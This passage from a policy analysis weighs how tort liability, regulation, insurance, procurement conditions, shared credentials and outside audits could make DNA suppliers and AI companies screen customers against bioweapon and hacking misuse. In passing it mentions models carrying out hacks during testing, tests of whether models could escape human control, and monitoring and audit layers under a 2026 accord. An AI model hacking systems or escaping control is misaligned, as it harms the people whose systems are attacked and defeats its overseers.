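Victims would most likely sue for negligence, meaning carelessness that harms someone. They would have to prove that the provider owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their harm and the harm was foreseeable. The details vary between countries and between American states, but a case is usually harder to win when a criminal was involved in causing the harm.

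American courts don't normally expect anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, plaintiffs sued companies that made the kind of fertiliser the bombers used. Federal appeals courts rejected both suits, largely because they thought the companies could not have foreseen that someone would turn an ordinary farm product into a bomb.

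Courts sometimes find that a company that deals directly with a criminal owes a duty of care to the victim. In 1999, an internet information broker called Docusearch sold a man the workplace address of a woman he was stalking, and he went there and killed her. New Hampshire's highest court ruled in 2003 that a broker owes this duty to the person whose details it sells, because stalking is a foreseeable enough result of such sales.

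Like the broker Docusearch, a DNA company knows its customer and exactly what the customer ordered. It would struggle to argue that misuse of an Ebola sequence was unforeseeable when government guidance describes that danger. An AI company that has published tests of its model's dangerous abilities would have the same difficulty. But Docusearch's sale endangered one identifiable woman, and a court might hesitate to recognise a duty to everyone a pandemic could harm.

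American judges often decide whether a company was careless by using a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. The DNA company's check costs $2.25 and prevents an average of $100 of harm, so skipping it would be careless. The company couldn't excuse itself by saying that most providers don't screen. In 1932, Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them.

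Victims must also show that a check would probably have prevented the attack, which in a civil case means a chance of more than 50%. In the simplified model, screening catches 90% of dangerous orders and half of refused attackers stop for good. A check by the company that supplied the attacker would then have prevented the attack 47% of the time if 10% of other providers screen, and 70% of the time if 80% do. A court might refuse to let a careless supplier escape liability because others were careless too, but the calculation suggests that liability works better once most of an industry already screens.

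A provider can also argue that the attacker's decision to commit a crime broke the link between the provider's carelessness and the harm. That argument is weak if the neglected precaution was meant to prevent such a crime. In 2003, a federal judge in New York allowed people harmed on the ground in the September 11 attacks to sue the airlines and the security companies that had screened the hijackers, because a crash was a foreseeable result of careless screening.

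### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the company was careless. Courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to companies that sell defective products. A gene that matches the customer's order is not defective in the usual sense, so victims would have to argue that selling it was unusually dangerous. They could more easily argue that an AI model with poor safeguards has a defective design.

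If an attacker gets past a company that screens properly, the company pays nothing under negligence but does pay under strict liability. Strict liability therefore gives companies a reason to look for precautions that a judge would never think to require. That could matter for AI, where a court may know little about how sensitive a classifier should be.

### Harm that a company cannot pay for

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied people and companies that could cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. They therefore take too little care, and may take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

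Shavell found that negligence gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Under negligence, a company that takes proper care is not liable, while under strict liability, care only makes it less likely that the company will have to pay. Companies will therefore take proper care with fewer assets at stake under negligence, though a company with very little to lose takes too little care under either rule.

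Without screening, a hypothetical provider has a 1% chance each year of supplying an attack that does $1 billion of harm. Basic screening costs $1 million a year and cuts the chance to 0.4%. Thorough screening costs $3 million a year and cuts it to 0.1%. Thorough screening is best for society because the screening and the expected harm together cost $4 million a year, compared with $5 million for basic screening and $10 million for none.

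The table shows the provider's own expected cost in millions of dollars a year. Courts regard anything less than thorough screening as careless, so the two liability rules differ only in the last two columns.

| What the provider could pay, and when | No screening | Basic | Thorough, strict liability | Thorough, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full $1 billion, always traced | 10.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
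| $600 million, always traced | 6.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| $600 million, always traced, paid ten years later | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| $600 million, traced half the time | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| $600 million, traced one time in ten | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

A provider that could pay all the damages it owed would screen thoroughly under both rules. With $600 million, it would do so only under negligence. If investigators traced only half of attacks, it would choose basic screening under either rule, and if they traced one in ten, it would not screen at all.

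A long delay has much the same effect as poor tracing. If a provider discounts future payments by 8% a year, a payment due in ten years counts for less than half as much as one due now. By then the provider may also have closed or thrown away its records.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who are never caught from those who can't pay, because earlier research had often treated them as the same problem. The two problems need different remedies. Better records help investigators find the supplier, and a court could make up for poor tracing by multiplying the damages, so that a company caught one time in ten pays ten times the harm. Multiplying the damages doesn't help if the company can't pay even the original amount.

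### When regulation works better than lawsuits

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on whether companies or the government know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm they do, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

DNA screening meets most of the conditions that favour regulation over lawsuits. Specialists can write one list of dangerous sequences for the whole industry, most suppliers could not pay for the harm a pandemic would cause, and victims might never learn which supplier was involved. Lawsuits cost less to run, since a court acts only after an attack while inspectors have to visit suppliers every year, but the cost of inspections is small compared with the possible harm.

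The case for regulating AI companies is less clear. They know more about their models than a regulator does, and the largest can pay far more than a DNA company. They also usually have a record of an attacker's requests and the model's answers, unless the attacker downloaded an open-weight model. But a pandemic could cost more than any of these companies is worth.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and companies can escape damages or fail to pay them. For example, a regulator could require every AI company to run some classifier against biological weapons, and rely on liability to encourage companies to run better ones.

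### Can checking make a company more liable?

Screening produces evidence of what a company knew. Prodigy, an early American online service, used software and staff to keep offensive messages off its message boards. In 1995, a New York court ruled that this made Prodigy responsible for a user's libellous post, much as a newspaper is responsible for the letters it prints. Another court had earlier protected Prodigy's competitor CompuServe from liability because it did not review what people posted.

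Congress reversed the result in 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services from most civil claims over what their users post. Congress wanted services to be able to screen posts without risking liability. But the protection doesn't depend on screening, so it also removed most of the legal risk of not screening, and American hosts can therefore ignore many complaints.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user whose conversations about violence had triggered its checks, but decided not to tell the police. In February 2026, that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the family of a wounded girl sued OpenAI. A company that never looked at its users' conversations would have had no such warning to explain. It might still lose in court for not looking, but only if a judge thought a careful company would have looked.

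This fear can also discourage reporting. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* lists worries about regulatory liability as one reason an AI company might not tell the authorities about a dangerous ability in its model.

A safe harbour could remove the legal risk that a provider takes on by screening. The law could protect a provider that used an approved screening tool, followed up every flag, reported what it couldn't resolve and kept its records. Victims could not then use a properly handled flag against it. The provider would also know how much checking was enough. DNA companies described uncertainty about this as their biggest cost.

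Whether protection from liability reduces misuse depends on its conditions. A bill introduced in Illinois in 2026 would shield developers of advanced AI from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage. Developers would qualify by publishing safety reports, as long as they had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, so a company could qualify without preventing much misuse. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

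Under a 2002 American law, a company gets liability protection for an anti-terrorism product only after the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed the product. The company must also carry insurance that victims can still claim against.

### What the courts have decided so far

American courts have not had to decide whether a DNA supplier owes the public a duty to screen, because there has been no known attack using synthetic DNA.

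Victims of terrorism have sued online platforms and crypto exchanges. In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled that Twitter was not liable for an Islamic State attack merely because the group's supporters had used its service like anyone else. But in 2025, a federal judge in New York let victims of Hamas pursue a claim that Binance had knowingly helped the group. Victims have a better chance when they can show what a company's managers knew, and Binance's managers had discussed its suspicious customers in writing.

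The best-known suits against chatbot companies involve harm to users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, brought a similar case against OpenAI.

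In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions before he killed her and then himself. Like the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case, the estate wants a court to make an AI company pay for what a user did to someone else.

AI companies may not be able to rely on Section 230, since it protects services from claims over other people's words and a chatbot generates its own answers. But someone harmed by a poison or a computer virus would have to show that the model's answer made a difference, which is difficult if the same information was in a textbook or an open-weight model.

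### New laws in the United States and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Breaking these rules can cost up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act sets similar requirements from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law gives victims of an attack a new right to sue, but a developer that broke its own published promises would find it harder to convince a court that it had been careful.

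These penalties are small compared with the cost of the checks. The hypothetical AI company in the previous section spent $5 million a year on classifiers. It would save money by dropping them even if it paid a $1 million penalty every year. The laws also let a developer choose what to promise in its framework, so a company that never promised to run classifiers could leave them out without breaking a promise.

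The European Union's new product liability rules go further, because they let individuals claim compensation without proving carelessness. They cover software, including AI, and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a product is defective, the company's liability is not reduced when a third party, such as a criminal, also contributed to the harm. Victims still have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but judges can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when the technology makes one too difficult to prove. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on negligence claims over AI.

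American federal policy could weaken state law. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), President Trump claimed in executive orders issued before June 2026 that federal policy overrides state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a law. One of its recommendations would stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. Depending on its wording, such a law could remove much of the pressure that liability puts on AI companies to screen.

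Other politicians want more liability. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from September 2025, would let people sue in federal court over defective AI systems. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, December 2026) reported that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and seek new rules after models carried out hacks during testing. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

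### The leniency proposal of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to get companies to report cyberattacks that use AI. Members considered ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to describe attacks and weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences", according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. They separately discussed reporting standards for AI developers.

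The task force recommended that federal agencies give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses in good faith. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes this as relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks. The task force also wanted to protect critical infrastructure operators from punitive action by regulators.

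The proposal mainly concerns companies that suffer attacks, not those that supplied the attackers. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reported that agencies would be lenient toward AI companies whose models carry out attacks, but the other two reports don't support that reading. The proposal is also a recommendation to regulators, so it would not stop a victim from suing anyone.

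The proposal is a kind of safe harbour for reporting. The United States already has one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about digital threats. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the law has repeatedly lapsed and been renewed for short periods, and that as of November it was due to expire again in December. Companies deciding whether to share a warning therefore can't rely much on its protection.

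### Insurance

Insurance could solve part of the judgment-proof problem, because an insurer can pay more than the company could. But Shavell showed that the companies that most need insurance have the least reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 in assets insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium covers losses they would never have had to pay.

Some insurers don't want to cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader one. Insurers worry that a fault in one popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, and those businesses may ask AI companies for better safeguards or for a promise to cover their losses.

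Legally requiring the hypothetical DNA company to carry insurance could give it a strong reason to screen. Suppose it had to insure against the full $10 billion of harm. If one order in 100 million led to an attack, and an attack had a 10% chance of being traced to the company, a fair premium would be $10 per order, or $1 million a year. If the insurer waived most of that for companies that screened, the $2.25 check would pay for itself. The premium would be due every year, so the company could not ignore the risk just because an attack might be decades away.

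This works only if the insurer knows how careful each company is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and to weaken them when they can't. An insurer could test a DNA company with fake orders or try to get past an AI company's classifiers. Judging whether staff followed up warnings properly would be harder.

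Compulsory insurance may also force out companies with few assets, including some that do little harm. The DNA company might be unable to find a $10 billion policy at all, because insurers have no past attacks on which to base a price. American nuclear plants dealt with a similar shortage by sharing the risk. Each must buy $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a common fund, bringing the total to about $16 billion. A shared fund also gives each company a reason to watch its competitors for carelessness.

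### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for a disaster before it happens. He argues for strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, and punitive damages (money a defendant pays on top of compensation) for near misses. A near miss is a case where an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more.

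Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and the developer and its insurers could pay only $10 billion. The other $90 billion would go unpaid, so the expected uncompensated loss is $90 million. If courts expected three near misses from such a model, they could add $30 million to the damages in each case. The developer would then expect to pay the $90 million through these cases, while it still had the money.

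Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts could easily differ by a factor of ten or more. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, so a $30 million punitive award would normally require more than $3 million of actual harm. In 2007 it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Punishing a company for a disaster that might have happened would probably face a similar objection.

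A lawsuit also needs someone who has suffered harm. If a DNA company ships a dangerous order and police arrest the buyer in time, there may be no victim to bring a suit, even though the company's screening failed completely. Larger damages would give companies more reason to hide near misses, and the task force was offering leniency for reports to prevent them from doing so.

Weil prefers strict liability because he doubts that courts can tell what reasonable care means for advanced AI. Shavell's 1986 result in favour of negligence assumes that they can. A court could compare a DNA company's screening with a published standard, so negligence looks workable there. For an AI company, the better rule depends on whether anyone can write a standard that stays useful as models change.

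## Which arrangements would make screening pay for AI companies?

In the invented example of two competing AI companies, a company that dropped its checks made $3 million more a year if refused attackers gave up. To keep the checks in place, an arrangement has to make up that difference by making checks cheaper or more useful to the company, or by making it costly to go without them.

Screening arrangements from other industries need changes before they suit AI. A DNA company can pay someone to look at every flagged order. Suppose an AI company answers 10 million requests a day and flags one in 1,000. Reviewing those flags at $14.04 each, the cost of a manual customer check in the DNA study, would cost about $51 million a year. The reviewer would also have less information, since a request to find flaws in a program reads the same whether or not the sender owns the program. Vetting users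 is cheaper. One $14.04 check on a researcher who sends 5,000 requests a year costs less than a third of a cent per request.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so its developer has to decide on safeguards beforehand. But only a few companies have the strongest models, so a rule or agreement has to cover far fewer firms than the 700 or more that sell DNA.

### A legal minimum for the most capable models

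Anthropic (2026) proposed a US law in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026. Amodei explains that the company had previously supported only transparency rules because the risks in 2023 and 2024 were too unclear to target well with binding rules. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview showed how good models had become at finding software flaws. He now wants a regulator like the one that certifies aircraft.

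The law would cover a developer that trains models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer would have to test whether its models could help with biological weapons or hacking, escape human control, or automate research that makes those dangers worse. It would also have to publish summaries of the results, report serious incidents within 15 days, and engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law passing.

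The proposal would let developers choose their own checks instead of requiring classifiers or identity checks for customers. Under one of its options, a government agency could act if the developer or the evaluator found that a model still posed a significant risk of catastrophe with its safeguards running. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. A developer would have trouble selling a dangerous model with poor checks. It also couldn't weaken its safeguards quietly, because it would have to publish a report when it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability.

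All this would raise P, the penalty a company can expect for not screening. Anthropic wants penalties for breaking the testing and reporting rules to grow with worldwide revenue, but suggests no rate. A company ten times the size of the invented one would have $1.3 billion in revenue and gain $30 million a year by dropping its checks. If fines for weak safeguards were 5% of revenue, it would risk $65 million, enough to deter it if the yearly chance of a fine were above 46%. The original invented company has revenue of only $130 million, so unless it spent more than $1 billion on research, the law would not cover it and it could go on selling without checks. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on models' abilities may make more sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

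A law could also fail for lack of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different plan, which would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release. The center could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if the center missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be nearly meaningless if the center were understaffed. Vague definitions can also make a law ineffective. The institute notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the definition of an attack that companies must report was still not settled.

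When Anthropic's proposal came out, it went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of that month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

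The states' experience suggests that a modest law is more likely to pass than a strict one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed to pass, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. A modest federal law would hardly change what the leading companies spend on checks. It could still be worth having, because it would make it harder for them to stop checking and could bind competitors that do less.

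### Purchasing conditions

A large buyer, such as a government ministry, could refuse to use AI from any company without effective checks. The November 2026 US policy on DNA, which takes full effect in October 2027, puts a similar condition on federal grant holders. No government is known to have set a comparable condition for AI. In the invented example, checks cost $5 million and the company's profit without them is $30 million, so keeping buyers who provide a sixth of that profit could cover the cost. The buyers would have to insist on checks for all the company's users, because a ministry's own staff are unlikely to be the attackers.

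The main difficulty is that a government department choosing an AI model may care more about leaks and reliability than about what other customers do with the same model, and it may even want fewer restrictions. RUSI recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department over limits on using AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Those limits applied to the government's own use, not to the screening of other customers. But a company that has seen a buyer punish a competitor for its restrictions may hesitate to add more.

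### One check for many providers

A biologist who buys from three DNA suppliers and uses two AI companies' models may have to prove their legitimacy five times. At $14.04 a check, that costs $70.20, and a credential that all five companies accepted would save about $56. An AI company could gain much more by keeping specialists who would otherwise leave because its classifiers block their questions.

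Somebody has to issue the credential, and providers have to trust it. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and ways to verify users. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which concerns computer security, suggests that an independent body could accredit experts so that each AI company doesn't have to. The experts' access might need regular renewal, or might end once they had fixed the flaw they were working on.

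IFP also expects a shared credential to expose suspicious activity, because it could link what one person does at several providers. For example, a user might ask an AI model about assembling a virus and then order the pieces from three companies, none of which would notice anything odd on its own.

A credential shows who someone is and where they work, but a vetted scientist can still misuse what they get. For that reason, *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends withholding one category of content from nearly everyone and making another available to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them.

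A credential also can't restrict access to a tool that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. It also cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

So far, progress has mostly been within individual companies. OpenAI reviews organisations itself and asks about their planned work (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*), and Anthropic runs its own programme for life scientists. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on a credential that would connect researchers, AI platforms and biotechnology suppliers. A hackathon team has designed a prototype, *Know Your Researcher Bio*, that would use the result of one review for AI tools, DNA orders and benchtop synthesizers.

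The main obstacles here are probably not technical. RAND's *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, which proposes tamper-evident records of how scientists use such tools, describes the technical parts as mature. It identifies two bigger obstacles that a credential would also face, which are that no one is in place to run a shared system and that the burden on researchers is uneven.

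Even a good credential gives a company no reason to start screening, because a company that doesn't screen isn't turning specialists away. A credential mainly helps companies that already screen to keep doing so.

### Sharing reports of suspicious users

When an AI company bans a suspicious user, they can open an account with a competitor. Suppose four companies have models strong enough to help an attacker, and each would independently catch 60% of attackers. Someone who tried all four would have an 87% chance of getting past at least one. If the first ban applied everywhere, the chance would fall to 40%. If half of attackers could evade the shared ban with a new identity, the average chance would be about 64%. Sharing bans therefore makes each company's checks more valuable to society, because fewer banned attackers can switch to a competitor, as long as they can't do the same work with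 an open-weight model.

Most people on a shared list of banned users could be innocent. If a company with 10 million users, including 100 attackers, caught 60% of the attackers and wrongly banned one honest user in 10,000, it would ban 60 attackers and about 1,000 honest people. Wrongly banned users now lose one service, but they would lose all the strongest models if companies shared bans automatically. Companies could limit this harm by sharing evidence, such as the technical traces of an attack, and letting each company judge its own customers.

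That would also be safer legally. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to refuse the same customer, and a few companies that control the strongest models would have particular reason to worry. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis for passing on someone's personal data.

Anthropic has proposed legal safe harbours and antitrust exemptions so that AI and biotechnology companies can exchange warnings with each other and the government. For computer security, the shared information would include vetting practices and ways users have got around safeguards. Congress has not granted these protections, and the existing law on sharing information about cyber threats has repeatedly come close to expiring. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, but they are not known to keep a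 common list of banned users. Companies have the clearest reason to share information when they are victims themselves, as Anthropic did after the copying campaigns targeted it.

### Outside testing and the White House Accord

Customers, insurers and regulators can reward a company for good safeguards only if they can tell which safeguards are good. Independent testing could give them that information.

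On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models for risks including hacking and biological and chemical weapons, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees the other three layers.

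The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same day. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

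Auditors could do everything the Accord requires and still learn little about customers. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* emphasises stopping models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which concerns what a model does by itself. The Accord's controls do cover biological and chemical risks, so an auditor could also test the classifiers, but the published commitments don't require companies to vet their users.

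A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Two people in the auditing business have complained that the Accord does not prevent this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and a commentator in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that auditors who do the work properly need protection from competitors who don't. Both would probably gain from stricter rules for auditors, but their worry is reasonable, since careful DNA companies face the same kind of competition. The chemical industry's experience is also discouraging, since hiring outside certifiers had no measurable effect on its emissions or accidents.

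To address this, Anthropic proposes an agency that would rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and could assign the best ones to companies at random. A common fund could pay the evaluators, who would publish their disagreements with a company's own assessment. The company would have something to lose, because a bad review would be public and could lead to penalties.

The US government has also written a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but in August the White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies left out of the briefing would have trouble deciding whether to take part. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter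 asking Trump to release the framework. A company that can't read the framework doesn't know how much checking is enough, though some secrecy may stop attackers from learning what the tests miss.

### Customer checks by companies that rent out computing power

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. The companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over limits on chip exports, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while no one can take back a chip after it ships.

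Requiring cloud companies to check their customers would put the cost on the cloud companies, but it could protect AI companies that screen from competitors that avoid all oversight. These checks are better suited to catching large training runs than misuse of finished models. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 2,900 chips for 100 days. Few customers need that much, so checking them thoroughly would be affordable. An attacker who has downloaded a finished model may need only a server or two, so a threshold low enough to catch that attacker would also require checks on thousands of honest businesses. Customers could also avoid the checks by splitting a large job between suppliers, renting abroad or buying their own chips.

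*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes going further by giving only approved users enough computing power to train the most advanced systems, so that governments could pause development. It treats the proposed US rule on foreign cloud customers as a strong precedent, but that rule is still unfinished. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) found that cloud companies' customer checks were still inconsistent.

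### The case against tight access

Vetting can shut out honest people whose circumstances are unusual. DNA suppliers already have trouble with researchers at good African universities who use personal email addresses, and an AI company that relies on the same signs will make the same mistakes. Small security firms may lose business to large ones that get access to a restricted model first. Defenders of vetting can reply that the alternative is often to refuse everyone, as Fable 5 did with most biology questions at launch, but this is persuasive only if outsiders have a fair chance of getting in. RUSI wants to know who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and how applicants can challenge a refusal. A shared credential could make those answers easier to find, but a wrong decision would then apply at every provider.

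Restricting access also means more surveillance. Anthropic's proposal would encourage AI companies to keep data for a short time so that the government can learn who is misusing models to hack. A credential that could reveal an attacker's activity across several providers could also reveal what an honest scientist asks and orders. Providers could keep their records separate and connect them only after a serious warning. This would protect most users' privacy but might miss an attacker whose requests each look harmless on their own.

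The third worry is that strict rules will protect the companies that are already ahead. When Anthropic published its proposal, Axios predicted that critics would accuse the company of this. The revenue and spending thresholds partly address the worry, because the costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. The proposal would also forbid the agency to favour a developer for reasons unrelated to risk. The Accord has no such protection. Its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and smaller AI companies have as much reason to distrust those meetings as small DNA firms had in 2009, when the largest suppliers wrote their code in private.

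Restrictions can also help foreign competitors. RUSI expected the June shutdown to push other countries towards open-weight models, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. This objection is stronger against limits based on nationality than against vetting based on what someone needs a model for, because a Singaporean laboratory that can qualify for access by explaining its work has less reason to switch than one that loses access because its staff are not American.
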